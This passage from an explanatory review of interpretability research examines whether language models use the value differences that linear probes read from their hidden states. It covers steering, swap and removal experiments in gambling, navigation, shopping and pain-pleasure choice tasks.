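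Most of that transfer may come from differences in balance. The balance is low in the last rounds of a game that ends in bankruptcy, and the prompt includes it. When Lee and colleagues removed the effect of balance from the hidden states, Gemma's shared direction did worse than random directions in all three games. LLaMA's shared direction still did better than random directions for the slot machine (0.66 against 0.59) and the wheel (0.67 against 0.57), but about the same for the investment game (0.655 against 0.649). The researchers call the shared signal weak.

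They also drew a scatter plot for each left-out game. The horizontal axis was the shared direction from the other two games, and the vertical axis came from the left-out game's own labels. Only horizontal separation is evidence of transfer, because vertical separation would appear even if the games had nothing in common. In the plots for the investment game and the wheel, most of the visible separation is vertical.

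A separate analysis predicted betting behaviour in each round after removing the effects of balance and round number. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a small number of active features. The order of the steps greatly affected the result. When the researchers removed the effects using all the data and then split it, the features appeared to explain 78% of the variance in whether LLaMA raised its bet after a loss on the wheel. When they removed the effects within the training data alone, the figure was 29%. The first procedure had leaked information about the test rounds into the targets.

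In all three games and both models, the features still predicted this behaviour under prompt conditions left out of training. They explained 6% to 33% of the variance, always more than shuffled labels produced.

Their last comparison serves as a prompt-text baseline. On Gemma's slot-machine games, the record of bets, balances and outcomes explained 14.0% of the variance in how aggressively the model bet. The features explained 16.7%, and the two together explained 20.5%. When added to a fuller record of 65 variables, the original hidden states still explained about 6 percentage points more. The features added 4.4 points when the researchers kept each game on one side of the split, but only 0.2 when they kept matching game states together. That is well below the 1.7 points they had set in advance as the smallest gain that would count.

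## Does the model use the value difference that it encodes?

A probe can accurately read a value difference from a model's hidden states even if that difference doesn't affect the model's choice. Researchers test for an effect by changing a hidden state while the model is running and checking whether the choice changes. Pushing hidden states along a probe's direction has often had little effect on choices, but some other changes to hidden states have shifted choices more reliably.

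### How information can be readable but unused

A linear probe and the model's later layers read the same hidden state, but they may weight its entries quite differently.

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, v + w and w, where v is the value of a gamble minus the value of a sure payment and w depends on the wording of the prompt. A probe can recover v exactly by subtracting the second entry from the first. Suppose also that the later layers choose the gamble only when the sum of the entries, v + 2w, is above zero. If v is 1 and w is −2, the hidden state is (−1, −2). The probe correctly outputs 1, which favors the gamble, but the sum is −3, so the model takes the sure payment. If the later layers used only the second entry, v would not affect the choice at all, but the probe would be just as accurate.

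Several kinds of intervention can show what the later layers respond to. In the table, h is the hidden state, d is a direction of length 1, h_source is a hidden state from another prompt, μ is the average hidden state and α is the strength of the push.

| Intervention | New hidden state | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole state | h_source | Whether the choice depends on anything in this state |
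| Swap one direction | h + ((h_source − h) · d) d | Whether the choice depends on the position along d |
| Remove a direction | h − ((h − μ) · d) d | Whether the choice needs the differences between prompts along d |
| Add a direction | h + αd | Whether a push along d is enough to change the choice |

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) swaps one direction to test how a model represents birth years. The original prompt might describe someone born in the 1920s and the source prompt someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

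Any large change can disrupt a model, so these tests need controls. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which tests a direction that distinguishes languages, compares each push with a push of the same length in a random direction. A convincing effect should also grow with the strength of the push and reverse when the push reverses. Removal has a different weakness, because removing one copy of the information may change nothing if the same information is also present at another token or in another direction.

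### Models that choose against the values in their hidden states

Luo and colleagues ran such tests on option values, using their probes for grid navigation and online shopping. In the grid, each step reveals only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every cell revealed so far. The value of a move is minus the length of the shortest remaining path to the goal, counting unrevealed cells as free, so it depends only on information the model has.

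In the grid, the probe often identified the best move when the model chose a worse one. In the shop, the probe was right and the model wrong in 39.8% to 43.9% of cases, while the model was right and the probe wrong in 8.3% to 12.7%. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation.

These figures help rule out that the probe detects only the model's upcoming choice, because such a probe would be wrong whenever the model was. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct preferred the worse product, the probe was right in 43.9 / (43.9 + 7.4), or about 86%, of cases, compared with 83% when the model preferred the better one. The models preferred the better product only 49% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

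The researchers then tried to make the models follow the values. Their first method pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction. Their second, Natural Value Transport (NVT), uses the way hidden states change when values change. For the grid, they wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was free in one and blocked in the other. For the shop, they compared the hidden states of two products in the same prompt. If Δv is the value difference in a pair and Δh is the difference in hidden states, NVT finds the B that minimises

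Σ w‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

where w is the weight of each pair and λ limits the size of B. In the shop, where Δv is a single number, the solution is

B = Σ wΔvΔh / (Σ wΔv² + λ)

B is roughly the average change in the hidden state for each unit of value. To raise an option's value by a given amount, the researchers multiply B by that amount and add the result to the hidden state.

The two-entry example shows why the methods can differ. The probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding 10 times this direction to (−1, −2) gives (9, −12). This raises the probe's estimate from 1 to 21, but the sum that determines the choice is still −3. If the value difference itself rose by 10 and the wording stayed the same, the state would become (9, −2), the sum would be 7, and the model would choose the gamble. NVT is meant to reproduce this second kind of change.

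The researchers compared the methods by measuring how quickly the model's preference for the better-rated option grew as they strengthened the push. A push along the probe's direction had little effect when scaled to produce a set change in the probe's estimate. When they made it as long as the NVT push, it increased the preference at some layers, but not in a consistent pattern. The NVT push worked more consistently, especially in later layers. Its length can't explain this effect, because neither random directions nor a scrambled version of NVT reliably reproduced it.

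Finally, they used the probe to pick the better option at each step and NVT to push the model towards it:

| Model | Grid maps solved, without → with steering | Average shop reward, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The shop reward runs from 0 to 1, and the largest gain there is about a quarter of the original reward. In the grid test, GPT-OSS-20B solved only six more of the 100 maps with steering than without it. Part of the grid improvement may have come from a safeguard that replaced any proposed move into a known obstacle or off the grid with the valid move the probe rated highest.

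NVT may change more than value. Marking a cell as blocked changes the model's map as well as the value of its moves, so the push may partly work by making the model treat a route as blocked. In the shop, the push, like the probe's signal, may partly reflect textual similarity to the request. The experiments covered only three models and two environments, and in the shop they included clicks on products but not searches.

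### From a PCA plot to a swap

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) first showed a visible separation between hidden states, then tested whether those states affected answers. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM-4-9B multiple-choice questions in two framings, one asking for the correct options and the other for the wrong ones. Every prompt ended in the same new token, which had no meaning from training, and they recorded its hidden state. On PCA plots for Qwen, the two framings were mixed in layer 1, clearly separate in layer 11 and less separate in layer 27.

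As a control, they shuffled the framing labels ten times and recalculated a separation score at each layer. The scores stayed low, while the true labels produced a peak in the middle layers, so the separation was not an artefact of the scoring method. But because the framings used different words, such as "correct" and "wrong", the hidden states could have separated by wording alone.

The researchers then replaced the new token's hidden state in layers 11–20 of Qwen and 21–40 of GLM with the one from the same question in the other framing. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points in all eight combinations of model, question set and framing, although some correct answers became wrong. On Chinese medical questions, for example, Qwen's accuracy when asked for the correct options rose from 77.1% to 80.3%.

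The researchers scored how similar each new response was to the original, with 1 meaning the same. The median was 0.88 when they swapped the new token's state between framings, 0.66 when they replaced it with zeros, and 0.62 when they replaced it with a randomly drawn state. Swapping the state of the last ordinary token instead gave a median of 0.98, so that token had much less influence. When they moved the new token before the question or the answer options, more than 95% of responses after a swap were unusable.

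This is good evidence that the hidden states affect the answers, but it shows less clearly that framing is responsible. If one state directed the model toward correct options and the other toward wrong ones, we wouldn't expect swaps in both directions to improve accuracy. A swap may instead combine information from two readings of the same question. Swapping states between two differently worded prompts with the same framing would help test this. The swaps also replaced the whole hidden state, including everything the PCA plot left out.

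### Pain and pleasure in a points game

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Gemma-2-9B-it choose 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The game comes from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), which tested the behaviour of nine models.

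Without pain or pleasure, Gemma always chose 3. It almost never chose 3 when that would cause pain, even if the prompt called the pain extremely mild. When the prompt rated pleasure from 1 to 10, Gemma chose 2 in about 98% of valid answers, but when the prompt described the intensity of the pleasure in words, it chose 2 only once in 400 trials.

A linear probe separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly in the first two layers, with an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.741 for a classifier based on word counts. Wording alone could still explain the perfect score, because every pain prompt contains the word "pain" and every pleasure prompt contains "pleasure". Checking for one of those words would also score 1.00. Bianco and Shiller scored the probe on the same prompts they had used to fit it, and the formats they describe give only 36 different prompts. As in the coin-flip example,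 a probe could separate so few prompts under almost any labels. They present the probe scores as descriptive and use interventions to test influence.

Before any intervention, the model's logit for 2 was 1.25 higher than its logit for 3, which corresponds to odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of 2. The intervention pushed the last token's hidden state after layer 15 along the average difference between pleasure and pain prompts. A push of 200 towards pleasure raised the logit gap by 0.94, and an equal push towards pain lowered it by 1.56, enough to favour 3 slightly. Pushes of size 2 or less had almost no effect. At layer 13 the effect was reversed, so a push towards pleasure made 2 less likely.

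For comparison, they pushed along the direction that the model's output layer uses to favour "2" over "3". This changed the preference by about 50 to 59, which confirmed that the intervention worked. The comparison doesn't show whether a random push of 200 would have had less effect than the push towards pleasure or pain.

Removing the pleasure–pain direction lowered the preference by only 0.125, and replacing the whole state with the average pleasure or pain state didn't change it. Bianco and Shiller suggest the relevant information may be spread across several parts of the model. They intervened only on the last token, so later layers could also have recovered the information from earlier tokens.

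### A failed intervention may have used the wrong direction

The clearest failure comes from *Representation Without Control*, the study comparing earlier gambling results that were final with those that were only on paper. The researchers found a direction in layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B by subtracting the average hidden state for results on paper from the average for final results. The direction correctly ranked 91% of new prompt pairs written in the same way, and 81% of pairs of casino and investment prompts that asked for a decision.

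They then pushed the hidden state along this direction while the model answered 648 of those prompts. The median changes in the wager and the chosen risk level were zero at every strength. The average wager, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, rose by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed towards final results, but it also rose by 12 francs when they pushed the other way. If the direction controlled the wager, pushing in opposite ways should have had opposite effects. The researchers stress that they tested one layer and one direction, and that the direction may track a broad contrast between open and closed situations instead of whatever influences risk-taking.

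A model may use information even if pushing its activations along one direction that encodes that information doesn't control its answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about carrying digits in arithmetic. A probe could detect when a carry was needed, but pushing along the probe's direction at a single token and layer did not reliably control the answer. The paper concludes that this direction isn't enough to control the answer, not that the model makes no use of carry information.

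Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, compared different directions for the same purpose. They found one in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by subtracting its hidden states for words such as "safety" and "certainty" from those for words such as "risk" and "danger". For another, they had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles. After each choice, they paired the chosen gamble with a new one, so the gambles the model kept most often showed what it preferred. They then fitted a regression that predicted these preferences from hidden states and used its coefficients as the direction.

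Zhu and colleagues found that the direction from the word lists had little effect on the model's choices in four new gambles. Pushing the model one way along the direction fitted to preferences made it more risk-seeking, and pushing it the other way made it more risk-averse. A third direction, fitted to the largest amounts the model would pay for the gambles, did the same. They chose the best layer for each direction using the same four gambles, which probably exaggerates all the effects, even the small one from the word-list direction. Bianco and Shiller also used a direction based on a contrast in wording, in a model of the same type, so a direction fitted to choices might have had a stronger effect in their game too.

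A probe's direction can also mix features the model uses with features it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing sparse-autoencoder features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. *Pretty Linear Liars* reports that probes without regularisation tend to favour directions the model doesn't use.

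Changing the direction doesn't always make a model's answers more accurate, though. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven methods of choosing a direction for this purpose, three of which involved training. None consistently improved accuracy on new questions, although the tests were small. One of the trained methods earned higher rewards during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks.

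Researchers who keep searching for a direction that changes the model's choice may also find one that has nothing to do with value. Bianco and Shiller's output direction had a very large effect on the choice between 2 and 3, but it would have had that effect whatever the prompt had said about pain. A direction that changes a choice is therefore evidence about value only if researchers have a separate reason to link it to value and test it on prompts they didn't use to find it.

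### Changing an option without changing the text

In most of these experiments, the prompts that define a direction also differ in wording. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, avoided this problem at the point of choice by giving the model identical text in every condition. A model first wrote six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". The researchers then ran the model over this text again and, during the passages about one place, pushed its hidden states along a direction that separated pleasant from unpleasant passages in other texts.

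The researchers turned off the push before asking the model which zone it wanted to continue in, so the push could affect the answer only through the model's cache, which stores results from earlier tokens for later tokens to use through attention. In five of the seven models, a stronger push towards pleasantness made the model favour the zone more, and a push towards unpleasantness made it favour the zone less. Random directions had much smaller effects. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so the push had not simply made the zone's name a more likely answer.

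The push seems to have changed how the model represented the zone's value as an option, rather than how it represented its own experience. The researchers repeated the test with passages about visits by a person named Maya. In the three models they checked, pushing during Maya's visits affected the model's choice about as much as pushing during its own.

The researchers also compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training. The pleasant–unpleasant direction was nearly the same throughout, but pushing along it had little effect on the base model's choices. Most of the effect appeared during preference optimisation, when a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. So a model can have a readable direction before that direction has much influence on its choices. The experiment shows that a difference the researchers created can drive a choice, but not that the models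 use this direction when they compare ordinary gambles or payments.

### A swap test for gambles

A swap between gambles could test the value difference more directly. Suppose a probe trained on other prompts gives a direction for the value difference. The original prompt offers a gamble worth 50 and a sure payment of 40. At a middle layer, the researcher replaces only the hidden state's position along this direction with its position for another prompt:

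| Source prompt | Value difference | Expected result if the model uses the value difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble worth 90, sure payment of 80 | 10 | No change |
| Gamble worth 50, sure payment of 20 | 30 | Stronger preference for the gamble |
| Gamble worth 50, sure payment of 60 | −10 | Preference shifts towards the sure payment |

If the direction reflected the size of the payoffs, the first swap would change the preference. If it reflected only which option the model was about to choose, the second swap would have little effect, because the gamble is better in both prompts. The researcher could then compare each swap's effect with the effect of rewriting the prompt with the new payoffs. If rewriting the prompt has a large effect and the swap has almost none, the model responds to value mainly through something other than the probe's direction.
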